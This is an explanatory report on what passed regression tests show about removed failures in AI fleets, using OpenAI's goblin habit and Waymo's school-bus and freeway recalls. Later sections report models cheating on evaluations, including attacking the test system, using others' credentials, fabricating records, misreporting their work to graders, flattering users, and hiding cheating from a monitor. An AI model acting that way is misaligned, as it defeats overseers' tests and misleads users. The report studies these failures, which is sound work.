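# Updating a Fleet of AI Models After a Fix: What Regression Tests Can and Cannot Show About a Removed Failure

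## How AI models are fixed, tested and updated across a fleet

Regression testing means running a stored set of tests on each new version of software to check that existing behaviour still works and past failures have not returned. Software engineers have done this for decades, and companies that make AI systems have adopted the practice. When a widely used chatbot or driverless car fails in a recognisable way, its maker changes the system, runs the tests and updates every copy. The conclusions that passed tests support depend on how these systems work and how companies change them.

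### Models, copies and updates

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A chatbot's model takes in text and produces more text. A driverless car's model takes in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and produces a path for the car to follow. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the model's outputs on many examples come close to what its makers want.

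A model counts as deployed once people outside the development team depend on it. By then it runs inside other software, which may include instructions added before the user's text, filters on inputs and outputs, maps, and rules about where a car may drive. A fleet is all the deployed copies that run the same model or software, whether they are chatbot sessions or cars. An update is a new version of the model or its surrounding software that replaces the old one across the fleet.

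A failure is a single event in which the system does something it should not, and a fault is whatever inside the system causes such events under some conditions. Users see failures, and engineers have to work back from them to the fault.

### What a fix can change

A trivial fault makes a good first example because OpenAI addressed it in four different ways. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and the habit grew in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure rates each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI had built one such score to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited,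 answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

OpenAI removed that reward signal, filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, and retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to the text the model receives before the user's request.

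Changing rewards or training data alters the weights, but only through further training, so users get the benefit in a later model. An instruction takes effect the same day but leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin instruction for users who want the model to mention the creatures again. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 still has the tendency and that a few words of instruction suppress it.

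Makers of driverless cars have similar options and some extra ones. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, takes instances of bad driving from the road, generates better ways of handling them, and trains on the improved versions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a separate onboard layer that checks each path the learned model proposes. A company can tighten such a check without changing the model.

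A fix can also keep the system away from situations it handles badly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. The restriction covered all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. US vehicle law calls the repair under a recall the remedy. This was an interim remedy, and the final one was still in development. The restriction reduced the chance of a car meeting deep water but did not address what the car would do if it met some.

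Real fixes often combine several of these. When Waymo recalled its cars over freeway roadworks in June 2026, it changed the software to recognise construction zones better, to rank them above other freeway hazards, and to slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to spot planned roadworks in advance, and gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had strayed into a zone. If the incidents stop after all these changes, it is hard to tell which one stopped them.

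### Why there is no corrected line to inspect

A library's computer might charge a late fee only on books more than 14 days overdue, when the rule is 14 days or more. An engineer can find the line of code that makes the comparison and change one symbol. She and her colleagues can then confirm by reading the code that a book exactly 14 days late will incur the fee. She should still run tests, since another part of the program may have relied on the old behaviour.

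A learned model has no single line of code that determines how it responds to a row of traffic cones. Many weights act together to produce that response, and the same weights help produce its responses to other things, so retraining one response can change others. OpenAI's goblin case shows this. OpenAI applied the faulty reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the prompt as in answers produced with it.

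Faults in learned models can sometimes be traced even when no line of code is responsible. OpenAI's engineers found a cause they could delete, a reward signal used in training. But an engineer can't tell from that deletion alone how the next set of weights will behave. She has to run the new model and count the mentions of goblins in its output.

A product's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited its code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes medical and clinical-research software that contains a language model. The model's supplier may release a new version, or someone may revise the documents from which the model draws its answers. Either can change the product's answers, so its earlier test results may no longer be valid.

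### Tests, suites and oracles

Suppose the library also runs a chatbot. A visitor asks whether the building is open on Easter Monday, and the chatbot gives the usual Monday hours, although the library is closed that day. An engineer turns this event into a test with two parts. The first is the input, made up of the visitor's question and the library's calendar. The second is the oracle, the means of deciding whether the output is right. Here she uses a simple rule that the answer must contain the word "closed". An output passes if it satisfies the oracle.

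She writes 39 more questions, with other holidays and other wordings, to form a suite of forty tests. She then adjusts the chatbot until all forty pass. This is a test-based fix, a change that a team makes in response to observed failures and accepts because the new version passes tests built around those failures. If the team keeps the suite and runs it on every later version, it is a regression suite.

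Even in this simple case, the test result can be wrong. The rule would accept the incorrect answer "We are never closed on a Monday" and reject the correct answer "No, we reopen on Tuesday". Chatbots also choose their words partly at random. The same question may get a correct answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth, so the team has to decide how many times to run the test and how many correct answers count as a pass. Zhou makes the general point that traditional testing assumes software behaves the same way each time and that there is a well-defined oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), and that machine learning breaks both assumptions.

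A third difficulty is that the engineer had the forty questions in front of her while she worked, so she may have ended up with a chatbot that handles those forty and little else. To guard against this, a colleague had written ten more questions and kept them from her. These are held-out tests, meaning tests that nobody used in making or choosing the fix. Forty out of forty on the first set and six out of ten on the second would suggest that the chatbot handles the original questions better than it handles questions about holidays in general. Once she sees the six out of ten and adjusts the chatbot to do better, those ten questions have been used to make the fix and are no longer held out.

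An oracle may be a rule, a reference answer, a person or another model. People are slow and expensive, so teams tend to shift the work to models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one product team that moved from grading by hand to grading with a language model. The team defined the criteria, and people recalibrate the grader from time to time. The team now runs two test suites, one to measure quality and one to check for regressions.

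Waymo goes further, using a model it calls the Critic to review driving logs, flag poor driving, and later check whether a fix has worked. The Critic, the driving model and the simulator in which Waymo tests new versions all derive from a single underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it surely helps with scale, since no human team could review hundreds of millions of miles. But if the underlying model is poor at recognising some arrangement of cones, both the driving model and the Critic may miss it.

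### From a reported failure to a released update

The cycle starts when someone, such as a user, an employee or the police, reports a failure, or when an automatic monitor like the Critic detects one. Engineers then try to reproduce it by sending the same text to the chatbot again or by rebuilding the road scene in a simulator. Failures they can't reproduce are hard to fix and harder to test for. The rest become test cases, and many teams start their test suites with them. For example, Anthropic offers companies that build on Claude a session on making a first test set out of real production failures.

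Developers then apply a fix, using one or more of the methods above, and run the new tests and the whole regression suite on the resulting candidate version. Some candidates fail at this stage. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model after internal testing, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved on laziness but did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users.

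Someone then has to decide whether to release the update. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Waymo researchers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) treat the decision as a risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the new version on the road. They aim to establish the absence of unreasonable risk, a more modest claim than the absence of failures.

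Companies usually release an update in a staged rollout, sending it to a small part of the fleet first and then to more of it if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, they can return the fleet to the previous version. OpenAI did such a rollback in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

The freeway recall shows the timing of this cycle. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. No car had to go to a garage, since the remedy was software and Waymo owns the whole fleet. The company began updating cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new version. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*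 (2026), in which Waymo described the remedy but listed none of the tests the new software had passed.

In the autumn, Waymo's cars were again driving in closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide and is working on another remedy.

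### One fault, many copies

Failures in a fleet are correlated because every copy carries the same fault, so if one copy fails in a given situation, the others are likely to fail in it too. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, there is little reason to expect the same mistake from the next driver, but the seven cars of 18 May in effect had the same driver. NHTSA's recall form has a box for the estimated share of vehicles with the defect. That share might be small for a cracked bracket from one bad batch, but Waymo entered 100% for the 3,871 cars on its form.

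The conditions that trigger a fault may be unevenly spread even when every copy of the model has the fault. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so most users might never have noticed the fault.

The size of a fleet matters, as well as how alike its members are, because a larger fleet gives a failure more occasions to happen. The number of these occasions is called the exposure, and it is the denominator of any failure rate. The 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November 2026 recalls appear to be its entire driverless fleet. Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day and a certain failure occurs on average once in a million miles. A single car would then fail this way about once every 27 years, and the fleet about once every two days. Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end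 of 2027. At that size, the same software would fail this way about twice a day.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). If each sent one message a week and one message in ten million triggered a failure, there would be about 120 failures a week. A tester who tried ten thousand messages from the same traffic would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing one.

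Suppose a company has seen some failures, changed the system, and run a test suite on the candidate, which passed every test. The suite is a finite list of inputs, and the oracle that judged the outputs may be wrong. The fleet will meet other inputs, in far larger numbers, in conditions the company does not choose. What can the company infer from the passed suite about how often the failure will now occur in the deployed fleet? Regulators have begun to ask this question. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, over the update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Anyone answering the question must first decide which later events would count as the same failure.

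## What counts as a failure mode, and what counts as removing it

A failure mode is a set of failures that share either what happens or what causes it. No two failures are identical. A Waymo car that passes a school bus in Atlanta in September and one that passes a school bus in Austin in December differ in street, traffic, light and perhaps software version. To say that a failure has come back, someone has to choose which of these differences to ignore, and that choice defines the failure mode.

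### Outcomes and mechanisms

When the library chatbot gives a visitor the usual Monday hours for Easter Monday, we can classify the failure by outcome or by mechanism. By outcome, the failure mode is telling a visitor that the library is open when it is closed. By mechanism, it might be ignoring the calendar in the chatbot's input. The two classes overlap, but each includes failures that the other doesn't. A chatbot that reads calendars correctly would give the same wrong answer if its calendar were out of date, and a chatbot that ignores the calendar would also leave out Friday's author talk, which has nothing to do with opening hours.

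For Waymo's cars, the outcome is passing a stopped school bus. The mechanism Waymo eventually identified is moving off because the software has wrongly concluded that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, uses both kinds of grouping. NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation by what a bystander could see, which was any car passing a school bus while the bus is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or finishing, or at any time while its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side) is out. Later, NHTSA asked Waymo for the causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes of that behaviour as separate items, without defining the three terms.

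A school district with cameras on its buses can count outcomes without knowing anything about the software. Sorting the same events by mechanism requires the car's internal logs, which Waymo holds. Waymo's engineers need to know the mechanism to work out what to change, but the danger to a child stepping off the bus is the same whatever the mechanism was.

A failure mode can be defined broadly or narrowly, whether by its outcome or its mechanism. NHTSA's definition includes a car that passes just as the stop arm begins to move, while Texas law applies to a bus that is displaying its stop signals, so the agency might count a pass that the police would not. A broader outcome, such as endangering a child near a school, would also include a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad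 (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, treated the collision and the school-bus violations as parts of one concern, but NHTSA opened a separate investigation into the collision. A mechanism can likewise be described narrowly, as "wrongly concludes that it is blocking a school bus", or broadly, as "misjudges what other road users are about to do". A narrower description makes it easier for a company to report truthfully that the failure mode is gone.

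### Four grades of removal

A company that says it has removed a failure mode may be making any of four claims, which differ in how much a single later failure would count against them.

| What "removed" means | The claim for school buses | What one later violation does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded cases now pass | The new software waits in every encounter on file | Nothing, since it is a new case |
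| The mechanism is gone | No car moves off because the software concludes that it is blocking a priority vehicle | Refutes it if that mechanism was the cause |
| The outcome's rate is below a stated bound | Cars pass fewer than, say, one in 100,000 stopped school buses | Adds one to a count that may stay under the bound |
| The outcome cannot occur | No car ever passes a stopped school bus | Refutes it |

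A fix can achieve one of these without the others. Deleting a mechanism will not make every recorded case pass if some of those cases had another cause. The failure rate can be low while the mechanism is still in place, as with the instruction that keeps GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins. A fleet could meet its bound and still fail every time at one bus stop already on file. If the outcome cannot occur, its rate is zero and the recorded cases pass. But the mechanism may still be there, and the outcome may be prevented only because another part of the software keeps the car stopped.

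The claim about recorded cases is the easiest to check, because the list is finite and a team can run all of it. The claim about a mechanism requires evidence of what caused the failure. An engineer might replay the log of a violation in a simulator with the suspect feature switched off. If the car now waits, the feature was part of the cause, at least on that occasion. A claim about a rate requires a definition of the outcome, a count of the exposure and a number for the bound. A claim of impossibility requires an argument about how the system works or where it is allowed to go, because counting can't rule out an exception in the next encounter.

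### From the August release to the recall

Waymo described the school-bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that is in a bus's way should move so that the bus can proceed. This feature was already in the software when Waymo issued a new release on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The older feature then gave moving priority over waiting, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

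On this account, an update caused the failure by combining two parts, neither of which was enough to produce it alone. The older feature had been in use without showing this behaviour, and a wrong prediction would have done less harm if nothing had acted on it.

Waymo dated the first known event of this kind to 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring found the event, and nobody issued a citation. News media reported a pass in Atlanta on the same day, which may have been the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. It drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary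 evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. The agency noted that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

That month Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses that had their stop arms out. They identified the interaction and wrote a software change. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo deployed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the issue, including figures on how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

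In the recall report, Waymo described its testing only as "successful validation." It did not list the tests, the pass criteria or the number of simulated buses. The most natural reading is that the updated software handled the recorded cases correctly, and probably some variations on them.

Waymo was more specific about the remedy. The software no longer prioritises making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This changes the last step in the sequence Waymo described, and the company did not report correcting the earlier prediction that the car was in the way. Changing the ranking makes sense because the car should now wait even when that prediction is wrong. However, the new ranking can help only if the software recognises a school bus with active signals. The update also included other, unspecified improvements to behaviour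 around school buses, so any change in the number of violations could not be attributed to the ranking alone.

### Violations that the mechanism may not explain

Waymo tied 12 citations to the mechanism, all within the seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November. Lawyers for the Austin Independent School District in Texas reported 19 violations in the roughly thirteen weeks since the start of the school year. Their count appears in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November to Waymo. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of the district's violations are unaccounted for. Waymo may not have finished sorting them, some may not yet have led to a citation, or they may have had a different cause.

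Some of the Atlanta cases also show signs of a different cause. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, December 2025) reported six cases there "since May". If any of them happened before 20 August, the August release cannot have caused it. Waymo described its October analysis as finding a rise in the rate of such events, which also suggests that there had been some before.

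Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, raised a different objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The recall report describes cars that stop or slow for a bus and then set off again, but Koopman observed that in many of the videos the car neither stopped nor visibly slowed. This is a strong point, because a car that never began to yield can't have stopped yielding to clear the way. He also argued that a bus with its door open isn't about to move, so a car has no reason to get out of its way. That is true, but it is consistent with Waymo's explanation that the software made exactly this mistake.

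The violations continued after Waymo began rolling out the update. On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district counted five more violations between that letter and its own letter of 20 November. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software, because the rollout took until 17 November. Waymo received its twentieth Austin citation on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The rollout was complete by then, so the old software could not explain that violation.

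In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the session as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests its engineers were by then looking at how the cars recognise a bus's signals, which is a different problem from how the software weighs waiting against moving.

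Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dates the next violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes video of the 19 December violation, in which the car slowed but did not come to a complete stop while an adult and a child were crossing in front of it. The recall report also describes slowing and then continuing, so the cause could have been the old mechanism, incompletely removed. But the car could equally have failed to recognise the signals, and the video alone does not show which happened.

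### A wrong answer from a person

The violation of 12 January 2026 has a fuller public account. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published its preliminary findings in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning in Austin. Shortly before eight o'clock, a westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

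The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there was no crash.

The outcome matched the one in the recall report, but the NTSB's account does not mention the car trying to get out of the bus's way. The car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it false information. Even if the remedy had completely removed the mechanism Waymo described, the car could still have passed this bus, because the instruction to wait for a bus with active signals does not apply once the software registers the signals as off. A test suite that ran only the driving software would also have missed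 the failure, unless it included wrong answers from the remote staff.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the car sent the question or why the agent answered "No". The software may have been uncertain whether the lights were flashing, in which case the agent's mistake added to a weakness in recognition. Or Waymo's procedures may have required the question. These mechanisms would need different fixes, such as better signal recognition, a clearer video feed for the agent, or a rule that no remote answer can release a car while a stop arm is visible.

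Whether the event counts as a failure of Waymo's system depends on what the system includes. In its December letter, NHTSA had defined the system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses. Under that definition, the investigation covers both a remote agent's wrong answer and a wrong prediction by the software.

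### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and announced it three days later. *Les États-Unis ouvrent une nouvelle enquête sur les véhicules Waymo* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the agency closed its preliminary evaluation and replaced it with the query. NHTSA wrote in its opening document that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and investigate what caused the later incidents.

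The size of that majority is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. The majority also doesn't give a failure rate, because it depends on how long the periods before and after the remedy were, how many buses the cars met in each, and how thoroughly people were looking for incidents.

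A query may end with no action or with NHTSA pressing for a new or wider recall, and opening one is not a finding that the remedy failed. This query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

How NHTSA judges the remedy may depend on how it defines the failure mode. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency describes the defect as one that could cause cars to pass school buses "after initially slowing or stopping". The car in the 12 January incident did that. Waymo could reply that the recall concerned only one cause of setting off again, and that a remote agent's mistake is a separate matter. The recall report supports both descriptions, since Waymo gave the outcome and then the mechanism. If the later incidents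 had other causes, the remedy may have worked as Waymo designed it to, even though the cars kept passing buses.

### What each party can claim

Waymo's most specific claim is about the mechanism. The company named the two parts of the software that interacted and described the change that keeps one from overriding the duty to wait. Nobody outside Waymo has publicly confirmed this, though nothing on the public record directly contradicts it, since no published cause of a later violation matches the old mechanism. Confirming it would require logs from the later violations that show how the software had assessed the bus each time. NHTSA has asked Waymo for equivalent information about earlier violations.

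When it announced the recall in December 2025, Waymo also said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The human rate could serve as a bound, but Waymo gave no figure for it or for its own cars. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If the number were 3,000 a week, the fleet would have had 24,000 encounters in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January, and the five known Austin violations alone would put the failure rate at about one in 5,000. Peña did not say whether an encounter means any school bus or only one with its stop arm out. If most of the buses were driving along, the rate per stopped bus would be much higher.

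How human drivers compare with Waymo's cars depends on the unit. Koopman divided Waymo's 24 violations in Austin by its local fleet of about 200 cars and got 12%, against roughly 1% for the area's human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, compared drivers by how they respond to a citation. About 98% of drivers cited in the autumn term did not receive a second citation. If all of Waymo's cars count as one driver, because they run the same software, that driver had 24 violations. Counting passes per stopped bus would be fairer than either method, but neither Waymo nor the district has published those figures. Human drivers did have a poor record on East Oltorf Street.

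Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is better evidence than a general statement about safety, because Austin's cameras recorded about one and a half violations a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, the district alone would have issued about thirty citations in the roughly twenty weeks of term between March and November 2026. If the cameras and police were working as before and Waymo's cars were still encountering buses, these violations have become much rarer in Austin. The improvement may be due more to whatever Waymo changed after January than to the remedy NHTSA is investigating.

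Citations also miss some illegal passes. In Austin, software flags the footage from a bus's cameras, the camera company's staff filter it, and school police decide whether to post a citation to the vehicle's owner. If a bus has no cameras, a pass can lead to a citation only if somebody else reports it. Waymo's first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. The claim therefore supports a low recent rate of cited violations, but Waymo has not disclosed how many encounters that rate covers.

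Austin ISD asked for more than a low rate. Its November letter demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". A guarantee means that the outcome cannot occur, so the violation on 1 December was enough to show that the November update had not provided one. The district concluded that the software changes had not resolved the issue. That is correct if the issue is the outcome, but the district's videos can't show whether Waymo had removed the mechanism.

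Koopman says a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, but need not be perfect in all of them. For most driving, that standard would set a maximum rate of failures. But a careful driver who sees flashing red lights and an extended stop arm waits, so in this situation his standard is close to the district's. He argued that until Waymo could meet it, the company should treat stopped school buses as outside its cars' operating conditions, for example by avoiding bus routes when children are travelling.

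The district's proposal and Koopman's would both work without changing how the software interprets a bus, because a car in a depot at eight in the morning cannot pass a school bus. The protection would have gaps, since school buses also run at midday and for trips, and Waymo would lose much of its morning and evening business. Waymo declined to suspend service at those hours, but it accepted a similar restriction when it took its cars off freeways in November 2026, after California had barred them from freeways in the state. While that restriction lasts, the cars cannot drive into a closed freeway lane.

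## The argument from a passed test suite to a removed failure

A company that offers a passed test suite as evidence that it has removed a failure is relying on four premises:

1. The tests represent the situations in which the failure occurs.
2. The oracle recognises the failure when it happens.
3. The tests did not themselves shape the fix.
4. The system behaves in use as it does under test.

If all four premises hold and the new version passes, the failure is gone, or at least rare enough that a suite of that size was unlikely to show it. Companies seldom state these premises. When Waymo wrote that it had deployed its school-bus update after "successful validation", readers had to trust that all four held. Each premise can fail even when the other three hold.

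### Whether the tests represent real use

Tests that start from reported failures have the advantage of covering situations that certainly occur. A team can also draw its tests from ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point, so that the mix of tasks resembles what users ask for. Many failures also cluster in a narrow set of conditions. Every school-bus violation involves a stopped bus with its signals on, so a few hundred combinations of bus, street and light might cover most of what matters.

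The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic objection at a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering, where he said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) he illustrated the point with a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion, would have taken the computers of the time more than 10,000 years. Testing only a sample may miss a whole class of inputs that the machine gets wrong. Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from understanding how the mechanism is built.

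His objection is stronger for learned models. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible twenty-word messages, and nobody can work out how a model will handle the untested ones by reading its weights the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram.

Programs with few enough inputs to test them all are an exception. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a modern computer can run through in minutes. The programmer Bruce Dawson recommended doing so in *There Are Only Four Billion Floats* (2014), after finding that a published function for rounding numbers up gave wrong answers for many inputs, including the number 1. A suite that contains every possible input covers every input that can occur in real use. Fitting the fix to the suite also can't make the results misleading, since there are no untested inputs on which the fix could do worse.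 The team still needs a correct oracle, and the program still has to run the same way in use as it did under test.

Some parts of an AI system may be small enough to check on every possible input. Suppose the rule that ranks waiting for a school bus above clearing the way takes ten yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the bus's signals are on. There are 1,024 combinations, and an engineer could check that the rule selects waiting in every one where the signals are on. She would then know that the rule is right, but not whether the learned model that supplies its inputs can detect that the signals are on. She cannot check that model the same way because it takes in camera images, which she cannot enumerate.

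When there are too many cases to enumerate, a team can search for failures instead of sampling. OpenAI uses AI systems it calls auditor agents, which alter a task, watch how the model under test responds, and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and making up replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in the test suite, OpenAI builds fixed tests for it. A search like this is much more likely than a random sample to reach rare failures, but if it finds none, that shows only that this searcher couldn't find one with the computing power it had.

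### Whether the oracle recognises the failure

Oracles for simple outcomes can be very reliable. A car's log records whether it was moving while a bus's stop arm was out, and two people who read the log will rarely disagree. When the judgement is harder, a team can measure how often its oracle is wrong by running it on cases that people have already judged.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied cheating with tests that asked models to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by permitted means. All five models cheated in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some models searched for the solution online, and some attacked the system that was running the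 test.

The obvious oracle for such a test, checking whether the submitted flag is correct, would pass a model that had looked the flag up. UK AISI therefore had a language model monitor the runs for cheating. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. UK AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because more than half the time they did not describe what they had done as wrong.

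An oracle's error rate on the old version's failures may not carry over to the new version, because a fix can change what a failure looks like. Suppose a model cheats in 14 of 100 runs and the monitor misses one cheat in ten, so it reports a rate of 12.6%. After the company retrains the model against cheating, the new version cheats just as often but leaves fewer traces. The monitor now misses six cheats in ten, and the reported rate falls to 5.6%.

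People miss failures too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 evaluation of Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, that found almost no cheating in most of the test environments. The evaluator skimmed the few runs that automated graders had marked as cheating and nearly overruled the graders, because the model's own explanations made the marks look like errors. A closer reading showed that the graders were right, since the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code and the difference was material.

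### Whether the tests shaped the fix

A fix is overfitted when it does well on the tests that shaped it and worse on others of the same kind. The library engineer can overfit her chatbot to her colleague's ten held-out questions without reading them. Suppose she makes twenty candidate versions, each of which answers 80% of all holiday questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any one candidate has about an 11% chance of getting all ten questions right, and the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 90%. If she picks that one, she will report a perfect score for a chatbot that gets 20% of holiday questions wrong.

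Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how large this effect can be even when there is nothing to learn. They gave each of thousands of imaginary cases thousands of random measurements and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then simulated an analyst who kept the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these measurements scored about 63% on the held-out data.

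Their solution puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the program works out the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers agree to within a threshold, it returns the one from the training data, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Only disagreements use up the budget, so a team can safely ask a very large number of questions before it runs out and they need fresh data. In the random-label experiment, this method correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

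Few teams could run a regression suite like this, because the method needs a large set of tests to distinguish the result from noise. An engineer whose chatbot has failed also wants to read the failed answer, which the method doesn't show.

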